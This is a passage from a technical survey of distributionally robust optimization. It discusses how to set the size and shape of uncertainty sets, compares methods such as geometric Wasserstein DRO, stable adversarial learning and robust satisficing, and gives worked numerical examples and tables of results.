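A thousand times as much data only halves the first radius, but it shrinks the second by a factor of 23 and the third by a factor of 32.

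Gao's radius holds at any sample size, whereas Blanchet, Kang and Murthy's general result holds only in the limit of large samples with a fixed number of dimensions. They extend it to many dimensions for the square-root lasso, a linear regression that adds $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute coefficients to the root-mean-square error. Their rule is

$$\lambda = \frac{\pi}{\pi-2}\cdot\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha/2d)}{\sqrt N},$$

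where $1-\alpha$ is the confidence level and $\Phi^{-1}$ gives the quantiles of the standard normal distribution. With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, $\lambda$ is 0.24 for 10 features and 0.30 for 100. In their experiments this rule predicted about as well as cross-validation, without the repeated training.

These results help explain why a radius of about 0.003 was enough for a valid bound in Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues' simulation. The simulation also suggests that even the new radii can be larger than necessary.

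### The least conservative bound

Some other set might do better than a smaller ball. *From Data to Decisions* (Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2017) looks for the least conservative method that meets a required level of reliability. It considers every continuous rule for estimating a decision's expected cost from data. A rule disappoints when the true expected cost is higher than the estimate, and the probability of disappointment must fall at least as fast as $e^{-rN}$, whatever the true distribution.

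Among all rules that meet this requirement, one gives the lowest estimate for every dataset. It is the worst-case expected cost over the distributions $Q$ that satisfy

$$\sum_i \hat P(i)\,\log\frac{\hat P(i)}{Q(i)} \;\le\; r .$$

The requirement does not refer to a worst case, so DRO is derived as the solution rather than assumed. The radius is the required rate $r$. This set allows outcomes that are absent from the data, unlike the usual KL ball, which has the two distributions in the opposite order.

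For small $r$, the estimate exceeds the average loss by about $\sqrt{2r}$ times the standard deviation. With 1,000 observations, a disappointment probability of roughly 5% corresponds to $r = 0.003$. In the constant-prediction example, the ERM model has an average loss of 0.09 and a standard deviation of 0.24, so the estimate is about 0.109. If we keep the 5% level as the number of observations $N$ grows, we can let $r$ shrink as $1/N$, and the margin above the average loss is again of order $1/\sqrt N$.

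The theorem assumes that the number of possible outcomes is finite and that the data come from the same distribution as future cases. It also concerns the tightness of the bound, and a model chosen by the least conservative bound may not have the best average accuracy.

### Conservatism from assuming nothing

Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna (2024), in *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics*, extend this work to corrupted data. An adversary may move a share $\alpha$ of the true distribution's probability anywhere before the data are drawn. Their set therefore combines the relative-entropy ball, for sampling error, with an allowance of $\alpha$ for corruption. They prove that no smaller confidence set gives the same guarantee of containing the true distribution.

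Yet the minimal set can be useless, because the worst-case risk is infinite if the loss has no upper limit, as in the contamination problem that Chen and colleagues study. This happens even without corruption, since the set still allows a share $1-e^{-r}$ of the probability to be placed on any outcome. At $r = 0.003$ this share is 0.3%. The set cannot exclude it because an outcome with a probability of 0.3% has about a 5% chance of never appearing in 1,000 observations.

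Chan and colleagues conclude that the conservatism comes from assuming nothing about the true distribution, not from DRO itself. If the distribution is known to be normal with an unknown mean, for example, the uncertainty set can leave out distributions in which 0.3% of the probability has moved far away while the rest stays in place. They tested this idea on a classical problem in robust statistics, estimating the centre of a distribution with a known, log-concave shape, such as the normal. The DRO set is never wider than the confidence interval based on the estimator Peter Huber proposed in 1964. The two are equally wide in the worst case, but in some settings that case almost surely never occurs.

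The argument convincingly explains why bounds can be infinite or very loose. It explains less of the loss in average accuracy, since group DRO lost accuracy on Waterbirds even though its uncertainty set contained only mixtures of the known groups. An assumed family can also be wrong, and then the guarantee fails.

### Centring the ball on a fitted model

Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2022), in *Hedging Complexity in Generalization via a Parametric Distributionally Robust Optimization Framework*, fit a parametric family of distributions to the data and draw the ball around the fitted distribution instead of around the sample. The ball also contains distributions outside the family, so a large enough radius can allow for the family being wrong.

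The table compares upper bounds on the excess loss of each method. $C_{\text{model}}$ measures the richness of the set of models or decisions, $C_{\text{family}}$ measures the richness of the family of distributions, and $E$ is the distance between the true distribution and that family. Each entry for DRO is multiplied by the variability of the best model's loss. The table omits constants and logarithms.

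| Method | Bound on the excess loss |
|---|---|
| DRO as a regulariser, small radius | $\sqrt{C_{\text{model}}/N}$ |
| DRO with a ball that contains the true distribution | $N^{-1/d}$ |
| Parametric DRO | $\sqrt{C_{\text{family}}/N} + E$ |

In one of the paper's examples, the family consists of normal distributions with a known covariance, so fitting it only requires the sample mean. With ten features of unit variance, $C_{\text{family}}$ is 10. If the misspecification error $E$ is 0.2, the parametric bound is 0.30 at 1,000 examples, compared with 0.50 for a ball around the sample large enough to contain the true distribution. But $E$ doesn't shrink with more data, so the ball around the sample has the smaller bound after about nine million examples.

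How parametric DRO compares with the first row depends on the models. It helps most when the decision rule is complicated, there are few data, and a simple family of distributions fits them well. For a simple classifier, DRO with a small radius already has a good bound and no misspecification error. Training on the fitted distribution without a ball adds a term to Iyengar and colleagues' bound that is proportional to $E^{3/4}$ times the highest possible loss.

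### Trading average loss against variance

The rules so far set the radius to secure a guarantee. *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2017) instead chooses the amount of robustness by what the model gains and loses on new data. Its version of DRO penalizes the adversary for diverging from the data, rather than limiting the divergence with a ball. Increasing the parameter $\delta$ weakens this penalty, and $\delta = 0$ gives ERM. For small $\delta$, the objective is approximately the average loss plus a term proportional to $\delta$ times the variance of the losses.

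With the chi-square divergence, the penalty is exactly $\delta/4$ times the variance as long as no weight would become negative. In the constant-prediction example, the average loss is $0.09 + (c-0.1)^2$ and the variance is $0.09\,(1-2c)^2$. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

$$c = \frac{0.1 + 0.045\,\delta}{1 + 0.09\,\delta}.$$

| $\delta$ | Prediction | Average loss | Variance of the loss |
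|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0.100 | 0.0900 | 0.0576 |
| 0.4 | 0.114 | 0.0902 (+0.2%) | 0.0537 (−7%) |
| 1 | 0.133 | 0.0911 (+1.2%) | 0.0485 (−16%) |
| 4 | 0.206 | 0.1012 (+12%) | 0.0311 (−46%) |
| 8 | 0.267 | 0.1180 (+31%) | 0.0195 (−66%) |

As $\delta$ increases from 0 to 0.4, the variance falls by about 20 times as much as the average loss rises, but from 4 to 8 it falls by less than the average loss rises. For small $\delta$, the average loss rises in proportion to $\delta^2$, while the variance falls in proportion to $\delta$. Lower variance also makes the loss less sensitive to shifts in the mixture. When the share of ones rises by ten percentage points, the loss increases by 0.080 for the ERM model and by 0.073 for the model with $\delta = 1$.

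Gotoh and colleagues prove that this pattern holds for small $\delta$ whenever the objective is smooth and strictly convex. They recommend estimating the mean and variance for a range of $\delta$ with the bootstrap, which repeatedly trains and tests the model on resampled data, and plotting one against the other.

In logistic regression on 569 breast cancer cases, $\delta = 0.2$ improved the mean log-likelihood on new data by 1.1% and cut its variance by 33%. At $\delta = 0.4$, the mean was about the same as with ordinary training, and the variance was almost 40% lower. In a portfolio of ten assets with only 50 months of returns, every positive $\delta$ lowered the mean utility, but $\delta = 3$ lowered it by just 0.07% while reducing the variance by 42%.

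Cross-validation on the mean alone would give the portfolio no robustness. The common practice of choosing a set with 90% to 99% confidence gave very cautious portfolios, because the confidence level is chosen without regard to the objective. Using the plot to choose the set avoids both extremes, but somebody still has to decide how large a reduction in variance justifies a given loss in the mean. The theory doesn't cover large values of $\delta$, where Gotoh and colleagues' experiments suggest the benefits diminish.

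The centre of the set also affects this trade-off. In *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021), a larger set again worsened the mean and reduced the variance. In almost all the experiments, the Bayesian version had a better combination of mean and variance than a KL ball around the sample because, according to the paper, it included outcomes missing from the sample.

### A separate budget for each example

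A single radius limits how much the adversary can reweight the dataset as a whole, so most of the reweighting can go to a few very hard examples. *Adaptive Sample-Level Framework Motivated by Distributionally Robust Optimization with Variance-Based Radius Assignment* (Sravon, Mazumder and Ibrahim, 2025) instead gives each example its own limit $\varepsilon_i$, which keeps the example's weight between $e^{-\varepsilon_i}$ and $e^{\varepsilon_i}$ times its usual value. With $\varepsilon_i = 0.7$, the weight can range from about half to about twice its usual value.

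Var-DRO tracks how much each example's loss fluctuates during training and gives larger budgets to the less stable examples. In each batch, it first sets every weight to its lower limit. It then raises the weights to their upper limits, from the highest loss to the lowest, until the weights reach the required total. The budgets start small and grow during training because early estimates of the fluctuations are unreliable.

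The experiments used CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), a version of its test images corrupted with noise, blur or snow, and Waterbirds. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Test data | ERM | KL DRO, one budget | Var-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.5 | 86.7 | 87.7 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 57.4 | 54.6 | 59.3 |
| Waterbirds, all test images | 82.0 | 83.5 | 83.9 |

Var-DRO lost 0.9 points of accuracy on the clean photographs, about half as much as KL DRO, and did better than both alternatives on the corrupted ones. KL DRO lost accuracy on both clean and corrupted images. These results are encouraging, but the evidence is limited. Sravon and colleagues report no repeated runs, so Var-DRO's 0.4-point advantage over KL DRO on Waterbirds may be due to chance. They suggest that the gains on Waterbirds come from better results on the worst group, but they don't report accuracy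 for that group.

The size of the uncertainty set can also differ between groups. *Per-Group Distributionally Robust Optimization (Per-GDRO) with Learnable Ambiguity Set Sizes* puts a Wasserstein ball around each group and an f-divergence ball around the group proportions, and searches for the sizes automatically. This suits cases where some groups are more exposed to change than others, for example because a new policy affects only them.

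### Setting the radius with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past errors to set a limit that future errors will rarely exceed. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that conformal prediction and Wasserstein DRO both correct a quantile of the observed errors, which is too optimistic in a finite sample. Conformal prediction moves to a higher quantile, while DRO keeps the same quantile and adds an amount that depends on the radius.

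With 100 past errors, one might want a limit that covers at least 90% of future errors, with 95% confidence. By a binomial calculation, the 90th smallest error covers that many only 42% of the time. The 95th does so 94% of the time, just short of the target, so a conformal method would use the 96th. If the 90th error is 2.0 and the 96th is 2.1, the correction is 0.1. If large errors are rare and scattered, the 96th might be 5.0, which makes the correction 3.0. A DRO correction of 0.3 would give a limit of 2.3 in both cases.

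DRO can be less conservative than the conformal correction when the data are sparse near the required quantile, and its limit holds for every distribution in the uncertainty set. However, the radius that guarantees the coverage depends on properties of the unknown distribution, whereas the conformal correction is valid for any distribution. Long and colleagues extend both methods to shifts between past and future errors, but the user has to supply an upper bound on the size of the shift.

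Past shifts can sometimes show how large the uncertainty set should be. Long and colleagues cite a method by Guo in which the set is a ball around a fitted prediction, with a radius set by conformal calibration across many earlier problems. Similarly, a company that has already installed its model in 99 hospitals could measure how far each hospital's data lay from the training data and use the 90th smallest distance as the radius. If the next hospital is comparable to the earlier ones, the ball has a 90% chance of including its data. But the radius may still be so large that the model's predictions are no longer confident, and data from a hospital in a country where the company has never worked could lie well outside the ball.

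## Can the shape of the uncertainty set be fitted to the data?

Yes, and a well-fitted shape can protect a model against a particular shift while making it much less conservative than a ball that includes the same shift would. But the model's average loss may still be well above that of ERM, and a shape learned from past data may not include the next shift.

### Why equal protection in every direction is wasteful

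An ordinary Wasserstein ball lets the adversary change any feature by the same amount. In the bird photographs, however, the background changes from place to place while the birds look much the same. A ball large enough to include new backgrounds also includes birds with impossible bodies, so the model has to perform well on both.

A small regression shows the resulting loss of accuracy. Suppose a feature $s$ has variance 1 and the label is $y = s + e$. A second feature is $v = y + u$ in the training population but $v = -y + u$ in another. The noise terms $e$ and $u$ are independent and have variance 1. Turning one population into the other moves the inputs by a root-mean-square distance of about 2.8, so a ball of radius 3 includes both. The following values come from Mehrabi and colleagues' formula for linear regression.

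| Training | Coefficient of $s$ | Coefficient of $v$ | Average loss | Loss after $v$ reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| DRO, both features may move | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| DRO, only $v$ may move | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the ordinary ball, the adversary can change $s$ without changing the label. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Stable Adversarial Learning under Distributional Shifts*, point out that a change in such a stable feature ought to change the label too. The adversary's examples contradict a relationship that holds in both populations, and they drive both coefficients to zero. Forbidding the adversary to change $s$ halves the loss in both populations. The average loss is still twice that of ERM, because $v$ is a useful predictor in the training population and the robust model does not use it.

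Divergence balls contain no impossible examples, but they ignore how similar the examples are. Moving probability between two nearly identical photographs counts as the same size of shift as moving it between two unrelated ones, so weight can concentrate on isolated errors. Real shifts are also often not in the direction that raises the loss most, as Li and colleagues note.

### Letting probability flow only between neighbours

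*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Data Geometry* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduces geometric Wasserstein DRO, a forerunner of the geometry-calibrated DRO discussed earlier. The method restricts how the adversary can reweight the training examples. It assumes that realistic data lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are features, and that links between neighbouring examples trace this surface.

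1. Before training, the algorithm links each example to its $k$ nearest neighbours.
2. It lets probability flow along the links towards examples with higher losses, for a fixed number of steps.
3. It updates the model by one gradient step on the reweighted loss, and returns to step 2.

If $p_i$ is the probability of example $i$ and $a_{ij}$ is the strength of its link to example $j$, the flow follows

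$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = \sum_{j} a_{ij}\,\kappa_{ij}\,(\ell_i - \ell_j) \;+\; \beta \sum_{j} a_{ij}\,\kappa_{ij}\,(\log p_j - \log p_i),$$

where both sums run over the neighbours of $i$, and $\kappa_{ij}$ is the probability at the end of the link that the flow leaves. The first sum moves probability uphill in loss. The second is a small entropy term that spreads it out again.

Suppose a mislabelled example is linked to five others, and all the examples around it have the same low loss. If we ignore the entropy term, it can gain probability only from those five neighbours, so its weight can rise to at most six times its usual value. In a KL ball, it could gain probability from the whole dataset. If the algorithm links every example to every other and removes the limit on the distance, it reduces to a form of KL-DRO.

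The number of flow steps replaces the radius. Liu and colleagues prove that the relative gap between their approximation and the true worst case shrinks exponentially with flow time. That worst case is taken over a ball whose radius is the distance the flow has already travelled, so a user cannot choose a radius in advance and be sure of protection up to it.

### What the minority gained and the majority lost

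One simulation closely resembles the regression example. The training data had 10,000 points, each with five stable features, four irrelevant ones and one misleading one. The misleading feature roughly equalled the label in the majority (95% of the data) and the negative of the label in the minority. All methods trained linear models.

The table gives root-mean-square errors. The overall error is the square root of the average squared error, weighted by group size. For the new method this is $\sqrt{0.95\times 0.493^2 + 0.05\times 0.492^2} = 0.493$. The last column gives the highest error across six test populations in which the misleading feature was reversed more strongly than in the training minority.

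| Method | Majority | Minority | Overall | Highest test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.339 | 0.876 | 0.384 | 0.892 |
| KL-DRO | 0.370 | 0.713 | 0.394 | 0.728 |
| Chi-square DRO | 0.411 | 0.744 | 0.434 | 0.757 |
| Geometric, 5 neighbours | 0.493 | 0.492 | 0.493 | 0.508 |
| Geometric, 100 neighbours | 0.379 | 0.673 | 0.399 | 0.688 |

With five neighbours, the new method almost halved the minority's error, and its coefficients were very close to those of the true model. Like the third model in the regression example, it had learned to ignore the misleading feature. But its overall error was 28% higher than ERM's, while KL-DRO's was less than 3% higher. The majority's mean squared error more than doubled, so it is hard to accept Liu and colleagues' description of the majority's loss as a slight sacrifice.

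Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how large the minority will become. Based on these figures, ERM has the lowest overall error when the minority makes up less than about 8% of cases, KL-DRO is best from there to about 29%, and the new method is best above that. Fitting the shape to the data protected the minority better here, but it did not reduce the loss in average accuracy on the training mixture.

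The same pattern appears in a classification test with 300 features, in which a misleading attribute agreed with the label in 85% of the training data. Liu and colleagues report accuracy for test data where the attribute agreed half the time and where it never agreed. Those two figures imply that accuracy at 85% agreement was 86.7% for ERM, 87.4% for KL-DRO and 76.9% for the new method. When the attribute never agreed, the three methods scored 15.3%, 34.0% and 76.7%. Compared with ERM, the new method thus lost about ten points of average accuracy but gained 61 points on the minority of cases where the attribute and label disagreed. KL-DRO gained about 19 points on those cases and lost no average accuracy.

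The new method's resistance to noise is a clearer advantage. When the researchers added one standard deviation to the labels of 20 of the 10,000 training points in the regression simulation, KL-DRO's error on the minority rose from 0.713 to 0.879, slightly above ERM's 0.845. The new method's error rose only from 0.492 to 0.537.

The results depend heavily on the graph. With 100 neighbours per point and only 500 points in the minority, the two groups began to merge. Probability could then flow almost as freely as in KL-DRO, and the errors came close to KL-DRO's. Liu and colleagues call this an extreme failure case and found similar results with 5 and 20 neighbours. It failed only on worst-case error, since the overall error fell from 0.493 to 0.399.

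On real radar data, the minority's gain did not make results worse for any other group. In this experiment, a small neural network classifies radar returns from the Ionosphere dataset as good or bad, with equal numbers of each in the data. One class is much harder to recognise than the other.

| Method | Easy class | Hard class | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 95.2 | 48.1 | 71.7 |
| Wasserstein DRO | 94.4 | 63.0 | 78.7 |
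| Chi-square DRO | 97.6 | 51.9 | 74.8 |
| KL-DRO | 98.4 | 63.0 | 80.7 |
| Geometric Wasserstein DRO | 96.2 | 74.1 | 85.2 |

The new method improved accuracy in both classes, likely because the classes differ in difficulty but, unlike the groups in the simulation, don't need contradictory rules, so one network can fit both.

### Learning from several environments which features may move

The regression example assumed that somebody knows which feature will change. Liu, Shen and colleagues try to learn this from several training environments, such as data from different hospitals or decades. In their method, stable adversarial learning, the adversary pays a price $a_k \ge 1$ for moving feature $k$, and the cheapest feature always has a price of 1. Moving an input from $x$ to $x'$ then costs

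$$\sum_k a_k^2\,(x_k - x'_k)^2 .$$

In linear regression, giving changes in a feature a weight of 10 in the distance that defines the uncertainty set makes the feature's coefficient count only a tenth as much in the robustness penalty, so the model can keep relying on that feature. Liu and colleagues prove that the weighted set is smaller than an unweighted ball of the same radius but extends just as far along features with a weight of 1.

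Training alternates between two steps. With the prices fixed, the algorithm alters the training inputs to raise the loss and fits the model to the altered inputs. It then adjusts the prices to reduce

$$\text{mean loss over the environments} \;+\; \alpha \times \text{largest gap in loss between two environments}.$$

To do so, it estimates how a small change in the penalties for altering each feature would have changed the altered inputs, and therefore the model trained on them. If the model does well in one environment and badly in another because it relies on the background, a lower penalty for the background relative to other features lets the adversary alter it more. The model then learns to rely on the background less.

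The method assumes that the unstable features give no information about the expected label once the stable features are known. If that were true, a sufficiently flexible model could ignore the unstable features without losing any average accuracy. But the assumption fails in some of the paper's experiments, where the label helps to generate the unstable features, as $y$ does with $v$ in the regression example. The table gives the prediction errors from one such experiment, with five stable and five unstable features. The link between the label and the unstable features weakens from environment 1 to environment 10, and the models were trained on the first three.

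| Method | Environment 1 | Environment 3 | Environment 5 | Environment 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.281 | 0.341 | 0.555 | 0.824 |
| Wasserstein DRO | 0.282 | 0.399 | 0.750 | 1.165 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 0.287 | 0.329 | 0.382 | 0.504 |
| Stable adversarial learning | 0.324 | 0.331 | 0.380 | 0.458 |

Stable adversarial learning's error was 15% higher than ERM's in the first environment and 44% lower in the last. Ordinary Wasserstein DRO did worse than ERM everywhere. Invariant risk minimisation, which has no uncertainty set, looks for a single model that is optimal in every training environment. It did almost as well as stable adversarial learning up to environment 5, with a much smaller increase in error over ERM in environment 1. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from comparing environments, and the learned set helps mainly when the shift is strong.

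The loss in accuracy was smaller when only one of ten features was unstable. The method's error stayed between 0.284 and 0.294 in all ten environments, while ERM's rose from 0.272 to 0.580.

The results on real data were similar. The researchers trained models on the prices of houses built between 1900 and 1919 in King County, Washington, and tested them on houses from six periods up to 2015. Stable adversarial learning had the lowest error from the third period on, but in the first two it did worse than both invariant risk minimisation and Wasserstein DRO. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the method loses a little performance when there is almost no shift. On coloured digits whose colours pointed to the wrong class, it was only 57% accurate, seven points better than guessing.

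### Learning the shape from the loss

Often there is only one environment, and the uncertainty comes from having little data. We can then use the loss function to find which directions matter. Suppose a regression line is $y = x$ and the loss is the absolute error. Sliding a point along the line leaves its error unchanged, so a distribution in which points have slid this way is harmless, while moving a point away from the line raises the loss.

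Ohnemus, Fochesato and colleagues (2025), in *Loss-aware distributionally robust optimization via trainable optimal transport ambiguity sets*, use this to choose a matrix $L$ that sets the price of movement in each direction. With $\theta$ as the regression coefficients, the worst-case risk is

$$\frac1N\sum_i |y_i - \theta\cdot x_i| \;+\; \rho\,\sqrt{b^\top (LL^\top)^{-1} b}, \qquad b = (-\theta, 1).$$

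For the line $y = x$, $b$ is $(-1, 1)$, which is perpendicular to the line. If distance is weighted equally in all directions, the penalty is $1.41\rho$. Doubling the weight on distance along $b$ halves the penalty, even if the weight on distance along the line stays the same.

Training has two levels. The inner problem finds the best coefficients for a given $L$, and the outer problem changes $L$ to lower the resulting worst-case risk. Without a further condition, the outer problem could choose an $L$ that made all distances so large that the set contained almost nothing. Ohnemus and colleagues therefore require the set to contain the true distribution with, say, 90% probability. They estimate this probability by resampling the data with replacement, and check that at least 90% of the resampled datasets lie within the radius. In a portfolio experiment without this condition, the set could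 shrink so far that it excluded the true distribution.

Ohnemus and colleagues tested the method on ten regression problems with a single input, using ten datasets for each. On average, both the worst-case risk and the true expected error were lower than with an ordinary Wasserstein ball. In the portfolio problem, the improvement was larger with less data. These comparisons show that a fitted shape is less conservative than a ball, but they didn't include ERM, so we can't tell from them whether the method predicts better than ERM.

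The resampling check has no proof, as its proponents acknowledge, and it may be too lenient when the data have many dimensions. A resampled dataset reuses the original points, so turning the original sample into a resampled one means moving only about 37% of the probability, whereas turning it into a continuous distribution means moving nearly all of it.

*Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) goes further by learning the centre of the set, the transport cost and the radius together. All three can vary with the context of the decision.

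### Constraining a single direction

Cost-aware sets take the same idea to its limit. Schuurmans and Patrinos (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization using Cost-Aware Ambiguity Sets*, first use part of the data to find an ordinary solution $\theta_0$. They then use the rest to calculate a number $\alpha$ that, with high confidence, is at least as large as the expected loss of $\theta_0$. The robust problem is

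$$\min_\theta \max_{p}\; \sum_i p_i\,\ell_i(\theta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i p_i\,\ell_i(\theta_0) \le \alpha ,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$. The constraint limits the distribution only in the direction that makes $\theta_0$ more expensive.

Suppose that, under a delivery plan, an order from district A or B costs 1 and an order from district C costs 3. Of 1,000 orders set aside for the calculation, 450 came from A, 450 from B and 100 from C, so the mean cost is 1.20. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample mean can differ from the true mean, gives an upper limit of 1.28 with 95% confidence. The set therefore allows at most 14% of orders to come from C. It doesn't limit how the remaining orders divide between A and B, because their split doesn't affect the plan's cost.

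A ball has to limit errors in every district's share. With three districts, a standard inequality for a total-variation ball gives a bound of 1.30, only slightly worse than the cost-aware bound of 1.28. With 50 districts that each cost 1 or 3 per order, and the same mean cost as before, the ball's bound rises to about 1.47 while the cost-aware bound stays at 1.28.

The robust solution's bound can never exceed $\alpha$, since the adversary cannot push the cost of $\theta_0$ above $\alpha$. However, a plan that was cheap in A but expensive in B would have a high worst-case cost, because the adversary could send almost all the orders to B. The robust solution therefore differs from the ordinary one only if this lowers the worst-case cost, which limits the loss in average performance.

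Schuurmans and Patrinos tested the method on a problem of placing three bicycle stalls in a city with 50 points of interest, where the cost was the distance people might have to travel. At 99% confidence, cost-aware sets gave tighter bounds than total-variation, KL and Wasserstein balls, and the chosen locations also had lower true costs. The balls needed relatively large samples to give useful bounds. So far the theory covers only problems with finitely many outcomes, and Schuurmans and Patrinos leave continuous distributions for future work.

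### When the next shift takes another direction

A fitted set can do worse than ERM or an ordinary ball if the shift affects a feature that the set holds fixed. In the regression example, suppose $v$ is unchanged but a faulty instrument adds noise with variance 4 to $s$. The fitted set, which allows only $v$ to move, does not include this shift. The model trained with it relies entirely on $s$, so its loss rises from 1 to 5. ERM relies partly on each feature and has a loss of 1.5. The ordinary ball of radius 3 does include the shift, and its overcautious model uses neither feature, so its loss stays at 2.

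Stable adversarial learning can make this error when the training environments happen to share a feature. If all the hospitals in the training data use the same scanner, the brightness of the images will look like a stable feature, and the algorithm may penalize changes to it heavily. A new hospital with a different scanner may then produce images with a different brightness, a change the adversary could hardly make during training. The simulations don't test this, because the features that changed in the test environments had also varied in training.

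Geometric Wasserstein DRO has a similar limit. The test populations in its main simulation lay on the same surface as the training data, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not designed for data entirely outside that surface. Frogner and colleagues used unlabelled data from the setting where the model would be used to restrict the adversary. Such data would at least show whether the new inputs lie near the training inputs.

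Loss-aware and cost-aware sets carry a different risk, because they exclude the distributions that would cause the largest losses. Both methods assume that future cases come from the same distribution as the sample, and the exclusion is reasonable if they do. If the population changes, the new distribution could be one of those excluded. In the delivery example, a new housing estate might raise district C's share of orders to 30%, and the true cost of the original plan would then be 1.60, above the bound of 1.28.

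Someone with data from several environments can check for some of these failures by leaving out one environment at a time, fitting the shape to the others, and comparing the resulting model's loss on the omitted environment with the losses of models trained with ERM and with an ordinary ball. With three hospitals this gives only three tests, and none of them can show the effect of a change that has not yet occurred at any of the hospitals.

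## Can a different objective reduce the cost?

A different objective can reduce the loss in average accuracy, usually by selecting a better compromise between average and worst-case loss, and only occasionally by improving both. Unlike the earlier remedies, which changed the uncertainty set, the four methods below change what training minimises. They give the worst case only part of the weight, accept a stated level of loss, subtract the loss that no model could avoid, or ignore a small share of harmful perturbations.

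### Mixing the average and the worst case

The simplest change is to minimise a weighted average of the two objectives:

$$\min_\theta\; (1-\beta)\,\frac1N\sum_i \ell_i(\theta) \;+\; \beta \max_{Q\in\mathcal U}\mathbb E_Q[\ell(\theta;x,y)].$$

A weight of $\beta=0$ gives ERM and $\beta=1$ gives DRO. *Learning Against Distributional Uncertainty* (Wang, Wang and Honorio, 2023) describes the choice of $\beta$ as a trade-off between robustness to unseen data and specificity to the training data.

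Tsang and Shehadeh (2024), in *On the Trade-Off Between Distributional Belief and Ambiguity*, show that this is still DRO, with a smaller uncertainty set:

$$\mathcal U_\beta = \{(1-\beta)\hat P + \beta Q : Q \in \mathcal U\}.$$

In the constant-prediction example with 10% ones, group DRO allows any share of ones, which gives a prediction of 0.5. Mixing with $\beta = 2/9$ limits the share to at most 30%, so the prediction is 0.3, the same as with the capped set. Any $\beta$ above 4/9 gives the same prediction as group DRO.

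For logistic regression with a Wasserstein ball and fixed labels, giving the worst-case loss weight $\beta$ and the average loss the rest multiplies the penalty on the coefficients by $\beta$. This has the same effect as reducing the radius from $\rho$ to $\beta\rho$. In the one-feature example, a ball of radius 0.6 removes all the model's confidence. Giving the worst case half the weight brings the confidence back to 0.70, as would a radius of 0.3.

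With CVaR, mixing ensures that typical examples always keep some influence on the model, which a milder $\alpha$ cannot ensure. At $\alpha=0.1$, for example, mixing with $\beta=0.5$ narrows the range of an example's possible weight from 0–10 times its usual share to 0.5–5.5 times.

Mixing the objectives keeps part of the guarantee. For new data from the same population, Wang and colleagues use the worst-case risk and an ordinary generalisation bound as upper bounds on the true loss. If both bounds hold, so does their weighted average, but it can never be tighter than the better of the two. For example, if the ordinary bound is 0.12 and the worst-case risk is 0.25, giving the worst-case risk a weight of 0.3 produces a bound of about 0.16. Tsang and Shehadeh bound the probability that the mixed objective understates the true loss by more than a given amount. This probability is at most the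 sum of the corresponding probabilities for ERM and DRO, and in common cases it falls exponentially as data accumulate.

Using the smaller set fully protects a model only against shifts within that set. The model that predicts 0.3 has an expected loss of at most 0.21 as long as ones make up no more than 30% of outcomes. If all the outcomes are ones, which the original set allowed, its loss is 0.49.

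Both papers also study bias in the estimated loss. The lowest average loss on a sample tends to understate the lowest loss achievable in the population, while DRO with a large enough set overstates it. Combining the two with some weight on DRO makes the estimate correct on average. The theorems prove that this weight exists but don't show how to find it. They also don't imply that the chosen model has the lowest true loss. Tsang and Shehadeh find that, when the best decision is unique, the unbiased weight shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt N$ as the sample size $N$ grows.

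Small weights can also have a large effect. The lowest value of the mixed objective is a concave function of $\beta$, so it rises fastest near zero. In the constant-prediction example, it rises from 0.09 to 0.25, and it reaches 0.21, three quarters of the way, at a weight of 2/9.

Wang and colleagues trained support vector machines to separate similar handwritten digits, such as 1 and 7. At a radius of 0.05, the mixed objective had the highest mean accuracy over 100 random splits, with $\beta=0.3$ slightly ahead of larger weights. Ordinary training had the lowest accuracy and the most variable results. The test images came from the same source as the training images, so robustness improved average accuracy. But flipping a label counted as a distance of only 0.25, so a radius of 0.05 allowed the adversary to flip up to a fifth of the labels. Accuracy peaked at radii between 0.005 and 0.05,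 so a smaller radius might have given DRO much of the same benefit.

### Stating an acceptable loss

A radius is hard to interpret, whereas many users can say how much average loss they would accept. Robust satisficing, which Long, Sim and Zhou proposed, starts from that figure. The user sets a target $\tau$, and training solves

$$\min_{\theta,\;\lambda\ge0}\;\lambda \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E_Q[\ell(\theta;x,y)] \;\le\; \tau + \lambda\,D(Q,\hat P)\;\text{ for every } Q,$$

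where $D$ measures the distance from the training distribution. The number $\lambda$, called the fragility, limits how fast the loss may exceed the target as the distribution moves away. At the training distribution itself the distance is zero, so the average training loss cannot exceed $\tau$.

That condition prevents the loss of confidence described earlier. For logistic regression with fixed labels and the Wasserstein distance, the fragility equals $\lVert\theta\rVert_*$, so training finds the smallest coefficients that keep the average loss within the target $\tau$. The coefficients can all be zero only if $\tau$ is at least $\log 2$, about 0.69. In the one-feature example, a target of 0.11 gives a confidence of 0.90. A radius of 0.1 gives the same model, but someone choosing a radius could easily pick 0.5 and get a model with no confidence in its predictions.

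Yan, Zhou and Guo (2024), in *On the KL-Divergence-based Robust Satisficing Model*, use the KL divergence as the distance. They prove that the constraint then becomes

$$\lambda\log\Big(\frac1N\sum_i e^{\ell_i/\lambda}\Big)\;\le\;\tau .$$

The left side is a tilted loss, which gives more weight to examples with high losses, and a smaller $\lambda$ increases that weight. The algorithm searches for $\lambda$ by repeatedly halving the search interval. For each value it tries, it has to train again to see whether a model can meet the target.

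The table shows the results for the constant-prediction example, where the lowest possible average loss is 0.09.

| Target | Fragility | Prediction | Average loss | Minority loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
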